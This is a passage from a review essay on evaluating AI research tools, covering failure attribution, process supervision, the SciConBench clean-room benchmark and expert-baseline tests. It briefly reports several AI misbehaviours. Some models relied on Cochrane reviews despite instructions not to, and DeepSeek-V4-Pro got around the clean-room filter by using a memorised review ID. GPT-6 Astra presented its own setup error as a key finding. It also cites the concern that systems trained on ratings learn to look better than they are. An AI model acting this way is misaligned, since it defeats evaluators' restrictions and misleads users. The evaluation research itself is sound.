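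Giving a model the whole log and asking which step went wrong takes less work, but Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that this works poorly. Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 51% of short logs (nine steps on average) and 36% of long ones (29 steps on average). It named the right agent more often, in 67% of short logs and 82% of long ones, which at least narrows the search.

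Makers of commercial tools rarely publish full logs, so *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the steps from what the tools' web pages display, using 100 questions chosen to provoke errors. In the five tools that showed their planning, fewer than 2% of planned actions rested on an earlier hallucination. When one error led to others in Gemini's and OpenAI's tools, more than 57% of the initial errors came in the first third of the run, so an early check could be more useful than a late one.

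Zhan and colleagues also counted how many of the user's restrictions, such as a request for full-time jobs only, a tool never acted on. OpenAI's tool neglected 4% of them and Gemini's 19%. A test that only compares sentences with their inputs would miss this, because every sentence in a report can be true even if the tool ignored a restriction.

### The case for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation that built Elicit, argued for designing AI systems around steps that people can understand and check. The alternative is to train the whole system on its final results without specifying the steps.

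Stuhlmüller and Byun's main argument is that results are often unavailable when people most need help. Nobody can wait 30 years to score a forecast about a vaccine. In such cases people have to trust the method, as engineers trusted the plan for unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts. For a literature review on iron supplements, they suggest asking whether each study addresses the question, has participants who resemble the user, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The system would combine only the studies that pass, and relax the question if none do. A person could check any of these answers without knowing the right conclusion.

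They also worry that if developers reward a system for results that look good, a capable enough system may learn to produce results that look good but aren't. For example, a research tool trained on readers' ratings could learn to sound more thorough than it is. They also expect that once a company has built its methods around final results, it will have trouble changing those methods.

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), researchers at Ought ran a simple series of steps on questions about scientific papers, compared the answers with a reference standard, then found the step that failed and refined it. More recent results also favour checking steps, at least on well-defined tasks. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with rewards for its steps outperformed one trained only on final answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports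 that splitting a task into the smallest possible steps made it practical to catch errors at each one, which more than offset the extra chances to fail. But a wrong step in a task like that is much easier to recognise than a poor choice of search terms.

### Does research divide into checkable steps?

Much expert judgement may not divide this way. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, argues that searching varies in quality and fits badly into the labels "correct" and "incorrect". *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training models to judge final results also made them better at finding the first wrong step, but the gains were smaller in agent tasks than in mathematics. Its explanation is that agents often fail because they omit an action or gather too little evidence, without taking any clearly invalid step. The blood-pressure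 tool that never found the trial in people over 75 would be an example. Cochrane's procedures show that experts can break much of their work into steps, but some of those steps, such as deciding how much a trial's flaws matter, still require judgement.

Reasoning can also fail to establish an answer even when each step is sound. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), a model had to say whether *Moonstruck* or *Please Give* had the director who was born first. It correctly established that *Moonstruck* did, then answered *Please Give*. Annotators examined 2,598 responses from three fairly small models. In 313, the reasoning either didn't address the question or didn't establish the answer given, and in 145 of those (46%) every step had support. Standard tools for checking claims against evidence caught at most 11% of the 145.

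Chu and colleagues did better with two further checks. The first tested whether the reasoning addressed the right question, and caught 67% of the cases where it hadn't. The second tested whether the reasoning led to the stated answer, and caught 57% of the cases where the model had reached the right answer but submitted another. A developer can add both to a test of individual steps. They don't test for missing evidence, and neither would have caught all the failures.

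Longer chains can fail more completely. Cudlenco et al. (2026), in *Authoring for Living Worlds*, had GPT-5 write stories for a simulation in six fixed stages. GPT-5's decisions at each stage were reasonable, but the details of who was where and holding what became inconsistent, and none of the 50 stories ran.

Fixed steps may also make a tool less capable. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a system as a whole can almost always improve its score on any single measure. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how dividing the work affects small open models' accuracy on mathematics problems. Gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems in a single attempt. When the work was split into four stages and each received only the previous stage's output, it solved 15.0%. This rose to 55.5% when every stage also received the original problem. For the newer Gemma-4-12B,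 the three figures were 86.5%, 45.0% and 82.0%.

Much of the loss therefore came from hiding the problem from later stages. The wording of the hand-off also mattered. In a three-stage version, one stage had to list the quantities in the problem, and telling it to include the relationships between them cut Gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. Giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets similarly restores its access to the evidence it has to use.

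Research tools may lose less than this, because dividing the work also lets them read more. The MiroFlow team found that several agents usually outperformed one, except on a benchmark where each step depended heavily on the one before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that multi-agent systems have roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent, and that designs with a verification step limit errors better.

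The drawback of fixed steps is a stronger objection to building a tool with them than to testing a tool step by step. A developer can let the agents choose their own steps, record what each one receives and produces, and trace the errors afterwards. The tester still has to check the final answer separately. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but it missed most of the invented promises that the agent added to the reply itself.

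## Do the tool's conclusions match those of expert reviews?

The most direct way to judge a tool's final answer is to compare it with the conclusion that experts drew from the same evidence. Cochrane makes this fairly easy because it has published thousands of reviews, each with a question, the studies used to answer it and a conclusion. The comparison tests how well the tool combines findings, which tests of extraction and citation mostly leave out. A tool can copy every number correctly and cite the right paper for each, but still draw a conclusion that no expert would accept.

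### The step from evidence to conclusion

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word *warrant* for a rule that justifies the step from evidence to a claim. In the blood-pressure example, the evidence is a trial in people aged 40 to 60, and the claim is that the drug works in people over 65. The warrant is that treatments seldom work very differently across age groups. Such rules have exceptions, so Toulmin's scheme also includes the conditions under which the rule fails and a qualifier such as "probably".

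Much of an expert's skill at synthesis lies in knowing these rules and when they fail:

| Task | A rule that usually holds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing study quality | A randomised trial shows what the treatment did | Many patients dropped out of one group |
| Reconciling conflicts | Larger trials deserve more weight | The trials used different doses, so both results may be right |
| Noticing shared data | Agreement between sources makes a finding more credible | Both sources describe the same patients |
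| Limiting scope | A result carries over to similar people and outcomes | The trial measured cholesterol, but the claim is about heart attacks |
| Stating certainty | Consistent results justify a confident conclusion | All the trials have the same flaw |

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to legal answers. Suppose someone has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites a rule that gives 30 days for civil appeals. Many citation checks would pass this answer because the rule exists, is on the right topic and does give 30 days. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong for this user, who might give up on day 40. The same answer and citation would have been right if they had lost to a private company.

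Taranukhin and Shwartz define a warrant as a relation between the claim, the legal authority and the context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. An annotator gives each important claim one of seven labels. The labels include "partial" for a source that supports only a narrower claim, "out of scope" for a source that doesn't apply to the user's situation, and "unsettled" for a point on which the authorities conflict.

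They tried the labels on 18 short answers that they wrote themselves, to six questions they chose to expose this kind of error. The exercise therefore shows that the labels are usable, but not how often real tools fail. A vague refusal also did badly, because it withheld information on points that are settled in law. The scheme should also work in medicine, with the patient's age, the dose and the outcome as the context, but an expert would have to label every claim.

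### How SciConBench works

Comparing whole conclusions takes less expert time, because experts have already written the Cochrane conclusions used for comparison. Jung and colleagues used this approach to build SciConBench, a test that had 9,214 questions by October 2026. A model rewrites each review's objectives as a question, such as what benefits and risks medical treatment has for women about to have fibroid surgery. The review's published conclusions are the reference standard. Medical students checked 100 questions and judged 92% faithful to the objectives.

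Expert reviews are hard to use as a test because their conclusions are already public. A model may have learned a review in training, and a tool that finds the review online can copy its conclusion without weighing any evidence. To address the first problem, Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews that Cochrane published after January 2025, the training cutoff of the most recently trained model in their main comparison.

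They ran a clean-room test, in which the tool can search the web but can't see pages that already contain the answer. Their software removes any search result that comes from Cochrane's own sites, has "Cochrane" or the review's title in its title, or appeared after the review. When the tool tries to open a page, the software withholds it if the text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand. The filter caught about 97% of the leaks, and about 7% of what it blocked was harmless. It stopped every copy of the target reviews and missed only indirect leaks, such as news coverage of a review.

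However, the rules need continual fixes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around them by querying a database of medical papers directly with a review's identification number, which it had memorised. Jung and colleagues have since fixed this. Earlier versions of a review can still get past the rules if they had different titles, and they may reach much the same conclusions.

The scores are the fact-by-fact precision, recall and F1 described earlier. An AI judge labels the facts, and it agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other.

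Suppose an answer contains 10 facts. The review supports 6 of them, contradicts 1 and does not address the other 3. Precision is the supported share times one minus the contradicted share, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the answer covers half the facts in the authors' conclusions, recall is 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 0.54 × 0.5 / (0.54 + 0.5), or about 0.52.

The penalty for contradicting the review is mild. If the review supports 9 facts out of 10 and contradicts the other one, precision is 0.81, even if the contradicted fact is whether the treatment works.

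### What the tools scored

Jung and colleagues tested eight systems on the 268 reviews. These are the F1 scores of six:

| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
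| OpenAI o3 deep research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Every system scored lower in the clean room. The best, OpenAI's o3 deep research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. Some of the fall could have come from the filter removing legitimate papers that mention Cochrane. But since little of what it blocked was harmless, most of the fall probably came from losing access to the review or to pages about it. Some models had used Cochrane reviews despite instructions not to rely on them. Because of those instructions, the open-web scores don't show how well the tools could report a review they were free to use.

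Searching didn't measurably help the three models that also ran without the web. In the clean room, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.006 higher than from memory, and the other two scored lower. With 268 questions, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.037 or more. Searching may have added little partly because a model could already know the answer from an older version of the review in its training data. Cochrane regularly updates its reviews, and most conclusions stay the same.

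The tools may also have lost some detail because they read a smaller model's summaries of web pages instead of the pages themselves. Jung and colleagues doubt this matters much, since commercial tools that run on their own software scored about the same on the open web.

A clean-room score doesn't estimate everyday usefulness, because in practice a doctor would be glad if a tool found the relevant Cochrane review and reported it accurately. The score is a better guide to how the tool would handle questions that nobody has reviewed yet.

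Scores had improved by September 2026, when GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room. Jung and colleagues used a different set of 185 reviews for this round, so the gain over 0.337 is only approximate. The two sets seem about equally hard, since Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on 100 of the older reviews and 0.323 on the newer ones. The six other models in the September round scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of any model, at 0.481, but the lowest precision, at 0.264.

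Jung and colleagues also asked the 268 questions of three tools that people already use, without imposing clean-room rules or telling them to avoid Cochrane. Google's AI Mode scored 0.361, Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, which is aimed at clinicians, scored 0.522. They conclude that these tools failed at synthesis, because the reviews were available online. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a tool may never have opened the review it needed.

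Between 51% and 59% of these tools' answers contained at least one fact that the Cochrane review contradicted. Like the rates per answer for legal tools, this rate depends heavily on the length of the answers. GPT-5.1 on the open web had the highest rate in the study, 84%, although its answers averaged 54 facts and the reviews contradicted only 4.3% of its facts. DR Tulu in the clean room had the lowest rate, 45%. It is a small open model with the worst F1 in the main comparison, and the reviews contradicted a larger share of its facts (5.3%), but it wrote only about 16 facts per answer.

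### Where the conclusions went wrong

To find out whether the problems came from searching or synthesis, Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 randomly chosen runs. They found synthesis failures in 18 and poor searching or choice of sources in 6, so at least four runs had both. Some models turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment works, even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others gave precise effect sizes that were in none of the sources they had retrieved. The sample is small, but 18 failures in 20 runs suggests that the true rate of synthesis failures is at least about two-thirds.

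They also looked for patterns in 30 of the written conclusions. One common error was misstating the quality of the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet reduces both cardiovascular disease and its risk factors. The Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low, and called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. The trials were small and short. A short trial can show that a diet lowers blood pressure, but concluding that it also prevents heart attacks requires further justification, which the answer didn't give.

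Systems also wrongly replaced separate findings about each outcome with one general conclusion, much as models do when they summarise single papers. This may be why nearly every system did worse on reviews of treatments, which report many outcomes, than on other kinds of review.

Jung and colleagues consider reversed effects especially serious, but their example is debatable. OpenAI's o3 deep research wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Both statements could be true, because open surgery is only one way to remove a clot. If so, the tool's mistake was to cover only one kind of operation when the question included several.

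### What a low score means

A low precision score can understate how many of a tool's facts are correct. In the clean room, the Cochrane reviews supported 45.0% of o3 deep research's facts and contradicted 6.3%. The other 48.7% were neither supported nor contradicted, but many of them may be accurate details of individual trials. If the reviews are right, between 45% and 94% of the facts were correct.

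The test also encourages answers that go beyond the review, because the prompt asks for strengths, limitations, conflicts and suggestions for further research. The authors' conclusions contain about 11 facts on average, whereas GPT-5.1's answers contained around 50. The judge also compares the tool's facts with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, but these are short too.

Low recall is harder to excuse. In the clean room, every model conveyed less than half of the authors' conclusions on average. Part of this shortfall may come from the authors' choice of which outcomes to mention, since another expert might have picked different ones.

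For comparison, Jung and colleagues took 100 of the reviews and submitted the authors' own conclusions as if a tool had written them. These scored 0.95, so the scoring process takes little away from a perfect copy. Jung and colleagues say that 0.95 isn't a human baseline. A second expert team working independently would choose different details and might disagree about the certainty, so it could score well below 0.95. Jung and colleagues didn't try to measure a human baseline, partly because a Cochrane review can take more than two years (a run of o3 deep research cost about 78 cents).

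### When the model already has the studies

Another way to isolate synthesis is to give the model the right studies and a fixed list of answers to choose from. Poor searching and extra detail then can't lower its score.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, compared models' conclusions with those of expert reviews, using 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. In their test, MedEvidence, the model must say whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, or answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, with 62.4% correct (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. The models were given only the abstract for about two-thirds of the articles, although the team had kept only questions that seemed answerable from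 the material.

The models did best when the treatment clearly raised or lowered the outcome and worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. In uncertain cases, they tended to give a more definite answer than the reviewers had. SciConBench's logs showed similar overstated certainty, but here poor searching can't be the cause. Asking the models to consider each study's design and grade the evidence didn't solve the problem.

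DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's answer and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies. But they determined whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 itself answer the question from that study alone. The 92% therefore mostly shows that if the model can get the answer from each study separately, it can also get it from all of them together.

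The 41% is in a way more impressive, because the model couldn't get the right answer to these questions from any single study, and guessing among five options would succeed only 20% of the time. Such questions can arise when several small trials are inconclusive on their own but show a benefit when combined.

Models may represent certainty better than they express it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) covers 22 open-weight models. The researchers could infer the strength of the evidence for a medical claim from a model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text), but not from the grade the model stated. If that also holds for the models inside research tools, some overconfidence may come from how the models express certainty, which developers could correct through training.

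MedEvidence used models from 2025 or earlier. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 86 meta-analyses from the Nature family of journals. It classed each conclusion as positive, negative or mixed. Each system matched the published conclusion in 51% to 62% of cases. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the differences are weak evidence that one system is better than another. Random guessing would match in a third of cases, and always giving the most common answer would do better.

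Better search results didn't improve GPT-5.4's choice of studies either. With its usual search results, it listed 48.4% of the studies included in the published reviews. When Xie and colleagues gave it only the included studies, it listed 48.0% of them. It may have used some of the others without listing them, or excluded them based on their abstracts. In eight cases, it listed no studies.

There is a similar gap outside medicine. Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, analyses datasets and searches the literature, then writes reports that combine the two. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports:

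| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

The percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. With only 19 synthesis statements, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. "Synthesis" also means something different here, since these statements interpret a new data analysis in light of published work instead of weighing one trial against another. Even correct synthesis statements may be harder for a scientist to confirm.

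### More favourable comparisons

Tools do better when the test compares pooled estimates instead of written conclusions. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies*, researchers used three AI search platforms in November 2024 to look for trials that informed a guideline on allergic rhinitis. The platforms found only 56.3% of the eligible trials and missed unpublished ones that appeared only in trial registries. Even so, the pooled estimates were similar to those from the full search.

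This is reassuring about one set of treatments. But trials with disappointing results are more likely to stay unpublished, so leaving out unpublished trials could exaggerate the benefit of another drug. The omission should also lower an expert's certainty, even if it doesn't change the average.

Two estimates can also look close and still lead to different conclusions. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a tool that carries out a whole meta-analysis, and used it to test whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than others. The tool estimated an advantage of 0.143 standard deviations for language models, which was statistically significant (p < 0.001). They compared this with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which had estimated 0.020 and found no significant difference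 between models and people (p = 0.53). Maier and Feuerriegel worked on both papers.

Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work on reanalyses. That tolerance is far too wide here because the experts' estimate is so close to zero. Any result from −0.18, which would mean that language models are less persuasive, to 0.22 would count as close agreement. Taherinezhad and colleagues also say that the confidence intervals largely overlap, but the overlap is small. The tool's interval runs from 0.059 to 0.226, and the experts' p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.08.

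The tool's question may explain part of the difference. It allowed comparisons with any message not written by a language model, whereas Hölbling and colleagues compared models with humans. In addition, one of the tool's eight studies was about which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. A reader who saw only the two estimates wouldn't notice these problems of scope.

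The most favourable results are for the tool otto-SR. Cao reports in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference presentation from May 2026, that it caught 96.7% of the relevant studies when screening, compared with 81.7% for human researchers. It also extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans. It reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost its significance in one.

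Cao describes this as superhuman performance. That description fits the screening and extraction results better than the synthesis. The preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested screening, extraction, bias ratings and pooled results, but not written conclusions. Two people also checked the tool's output before the final analyses.

Some of the 50 additional studies probably appeared after the original reviews, and the authors may have missed others. If a test treats the published review as correct, a tool that finds such studies and rightly changes the conclusion will score lower. SciConBench's clean room partly avoids this problem by hiding anything newer than the review, but it can't correct for older studies the authors overlooked.

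## What counts as expert performance when experts disagree or make mistakes?

SciConBench has no expert baseline, so its best clean-room score, 0.411, is hard to interpret. The tool with that score is nearly as good as a second team of Cochrane reviewers if the team would have scored 0.45, but far worse if the team would have scored 0.9. An expert baseline would settle this, but the tester first has to decide which experts to measure and what to count as correct when they contradict each other.

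### Four standards

A tester can compare a tool with the *average expert* or the *best expert*. Both comparisons need a set of correct answers to score against. One option is the panel's *consensus*, meaning the answer that most of the experts gave when working independently. Another is an *adjudicated answer*, which somebody decides on after going back to the evidence.

Suppose three experts and a tool each judge whether 10 trials have a high or low risk of bias. An adjudicator then reads every trial's protocol and makes the final judgment on each. In three trials, the tool noticed that the investigators had changed the main outcome partway through, but most of the experts missed it. The tool misjudged two other trials that all three experts got right.

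| | Matches the adjudicated answer | Matches the panel's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Expert B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Expert C | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Tool | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The tool beats the average expert (7.3) but not the best one when scored against the adjudicated answers. It does worse than all three experts when scored against the majority answers, although it is more accurate than two of them. This is partly because each expert's vote helped form the majority, and partly because the tool loses a point whenever it is right and the majority is wrong.

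Consensus works well if experts make unrelated mistakes. When three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if they all learned the same rule of thumb, the majority will be wrong wherever the rule fails.

Adjudication can correct a mistake that all the experts share only if the adjudicator also reviews the items on which they agreed. Many teams review only the disagreements, to save time. In the example, all three experts were wrong about one trial, so an adjudicator who skipped unanimous verdicts would have left that mistake in the answer key. The tool would then have scored 7 and the average expert 8.3, reversing the result. Similar mistakes can occur in extraction studies, where researchers have had to correct their own answers after finding that a tool's answers differed from theirs.

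### Putting the tool in an expert's place

Replacement tests avoid the need for an answer key by treating the tool as one more expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give this procedure:

1. At least three experts label a sample of 50 to 100 items, and the tool labels them too.
2. The tester leaves out one expert. For each item, the tester counts how many of the remaining experts agree with the tool, and how many agree with the expert left out.
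3. The tester works out the share of items on which the tool did at least as well as that expert, and the share on which the expert did at least as well as the tool. Ties count towards both.
4. The tester subtracts an allowance from the expert's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The tool beats the expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's reduced share.
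6. The tester repeats this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The tool passes if it beats at least half of them.

In the invented example, the tool does at least as well as expert A on 7 of the 10 trials, and A does at least as well as the tool on all 10. Subtracting the allowance of 0.2 lowers A's share from 1.0 to 0.8, which is still above the tool's 0.7. The figures for expert B are the same. Against expert C, the tool has 0.7 and C has 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so they tie. The tool therefore beats none of the experts, even though it is more accurate than B and C. It would still fail if a much larger sample gave the same shares.

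Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the test counts exact matches, a tool that always gives the majority answer does as well as possible, so the test can't reward a tool for being right when the panel is wrong. The test's allowance is also generous, and it is largest when the tool is compared with experts, even though mistakes often matter most in expert work.

A model that passes on one kind of question may not pass on another. Calderon and colleagues tested models from 2024 on images of skin lesions that six people had scored. The models passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

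Another kind of replacement test measures how well the whole panel agrees, with and without the tool. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. The software draws a random sample of items with three human labels each and calculates alpha. It then replaces one label per item with the tool's and recalculates. It repeats this several hundred times and passes the tool if disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repeats.

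The tool in the example would also fail this test. If disagreement is measured as a simple percentage instead of with alpha, pairs of experts disagree 20% of the time. Replacing one expert with the tool raises this to about 38% on average, which is above the 22% the rule would allow.

Because this method doesn't track who gave which label, the experts don't all have to label the same items. That is useful when each item is a long report and a specialist has time for only a few. In simulations with 200 items, Omar and colleagues' test passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of photographs with known labels, it passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as a typical person and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But people labelled those photographs correctly 94% of the time, so the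 consensus was nearly always right. The consensus may be wrong more often when experts judge how much a trial's flaws matter.

Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with whichever prompt worked best. The higher figure slightly overstates performance because each model got up to five attempts.

### When the experts barely agree

When experts disagree a lot, a tool will usually fail the alternative annotator test because the comparisons become noisy. In Omar and colleagues' test, the permitted loss grows with the disagreement, so a model that answers at random can pass once human alpha drops below 0.1. They recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.

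*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, a study of 24 papers on a virus and breast cancer, shows how hard such results are to interpret. Seven experts from one South African university took part, with three assigned to each paper. Their agreement on the multiple-choice questions, measured by alpha, was 0.34.

The researchers considered this misleading, because at least two of the three experts had chosen the same answer 92% of the time. But at least two of three people will often match by chance, and they always will if a question has only two options. With four options, as in the questions about causal criteria, three people choosing at random would produce at least one match 62.5% of the time. On the other hand, alpha, like kappa, can understate agreement when one answer is very common. The experts' actual level of agreement probably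 lies between the two figures.

After seeing the low alpha, the researchers designed their own measures. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer, with and without a model as the fourth rater.

A weakness of this measure is that a model could agree with the minority in every split decision without lowering the panel's agreement. When two of three experts agree, one pair in three matches. Adding a model that agrees with the majority raises this to three pairs in six, but adding one that agrees with the third expert gives two in six, the same share as before. Google's two Gemini models tended to agree with the outlier, and adding their multiple-choice answers had no measurable effect on the panel's agreement.

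GPT-5's result on these questions is more informative because adding GPT-5 to the panel significantly raised agreement, whereas adding another expert of the same kind would, on average, have left it unchanged. GPT-5 was therefore closer to the panel's typical view than its members were, though it could share the panel's mistakes.

The overall conclusion that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were "indistinguishable" from experts means only that agreement didn't fall significantly, which is more likely with a small sample. Omar and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on the tool, so it normally fails if the sample is small or noisy.

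The researchers also dropped all the questions that allowed several answers, because experts had sometimes chosen opposite ones, such as "appropriate methodology" and "inappropriate methodology". This was reasonable, since the models had trouble with the format too, but it removed the questions on which the experts agreed least.

Even so, comparison with the panel could expose a bad judgement. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates. The experts usually scored papers between 0 and 4 out of 10 for the number of causal criteria met, but the Gemini models gave this one 8 and 10.

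When experts agree only a little, a tool "matches" them if it disagrees with each expert about as much as they disagree with one another. Whether that is good enough depends on why the experts differ. In this study, only four of the 336 sets of multiple-choice answers had one expert saying that a paper supported a claim and another saying that it refuted the claim. In the written answers, the experts mostly made different but valid points, so a combined answer was a better reference than any one expert's. When experts do contradict each other, a tester can have someone decide between them or accept both answers.

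Readers can also give similar ratings despite noticing different things. GPT-5 rated the papers' reliability much as the experts did. Yet given the full papers, it found only one of the 13 internal contradictions that a human evaluator had identified. It found 12 when the researchers showed it only the relevant passages. It also found five that the evaluator had missed, and reported two that weren't real. Most of the contradictions mattered little to the papers' reliability, which may be why the ratings still agreed.

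### The average lawyer

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, tested AI products for legal research and is one of the few tests that directly measured how well an average expert performs. Large law firms supplied about 200 questions on American law, with reference answers. A separate firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research, who had two weeks to answer the same questions using anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

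Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. A correct and well-presented answer with no valid source could therefore score at most 60%.

The four AI products, Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%, while the lawyers scored 69%. The specialised products were no more accurate than ChatGPT on average, but scored 6 percentage points higher on sources.

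The lawyers' score is useful because it shows how far competent professionals fall short of a reference answer that other professionals wrote. Some of the shortfall may reflect style. Vals AI notes that the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products and wrote shorter answers, which may have omitted details in the reference. Some clients might prefer those shorter answers.

Some of the published comparisons are inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the AI products did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. Those figures would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the reported lead is only 5 to 9 points. The larger margins may compare the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question. Until that is clear, the overall scores are safer to use.

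The lawyers did better on four of the 10 types of question. Vals AI attributes this to their understanding of context, their handling of several jurisdictions and their judgement in combining sources. The evidence on jurisdictions is thin, since only 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction and only one question asked for a survey of all 50 states. The format may have held the lawyers back, because they couldn't ask follow-up questions.

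The largest vendors did not take part in the Vals AI study, including LexisNexis and Westlaw, whose tools Magesh and colleagues had tested in 2024. Vals AI invited the most widely used vendors, but it tested only those that agreed and let them withdraw before publication. Some vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier study did not join this one. The results therefore cover four willing participants, and a vendor that expected to do badly had good reason to decline.

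### What an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, applies a stricter standard by asking whether it would accept the work from its own staff. For its first test, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of an employee's requirements that the output meets. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the output scored 100%. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

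Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Its report might have met most of the requirements on a checklist, even though this key finding came from a mistake in the set-up.

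*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second test in November. Graders marked the work by hand, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The same piece of work can therefore pass or fail depending on whether it is held to the standard of a contractor or an employee.

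In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They had trouble identifying the most important findings, and they rated their own output higher than better work by people. A tool with these weaknesses could cite every source correctly and still write a poor review.

"None passed" describes only the tasks that Epoch kept. Before the October report, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough. There were also few tasks, all from one organisation. A requirement also differs from a measured baseline, because an employee's first draft may need corrections too. For example, both the lawyers and the AI products in Vals AI's test would have failed if it had required a perfect score.

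### Which answer experts prefer

Some studies set no standard and instead have experts choose which of two answers they prefer. In an evaluation of OpenScholar, a tool that answers scientific questions from published papers, experts compared its answers with those written by other experts and often preferred the tool's.

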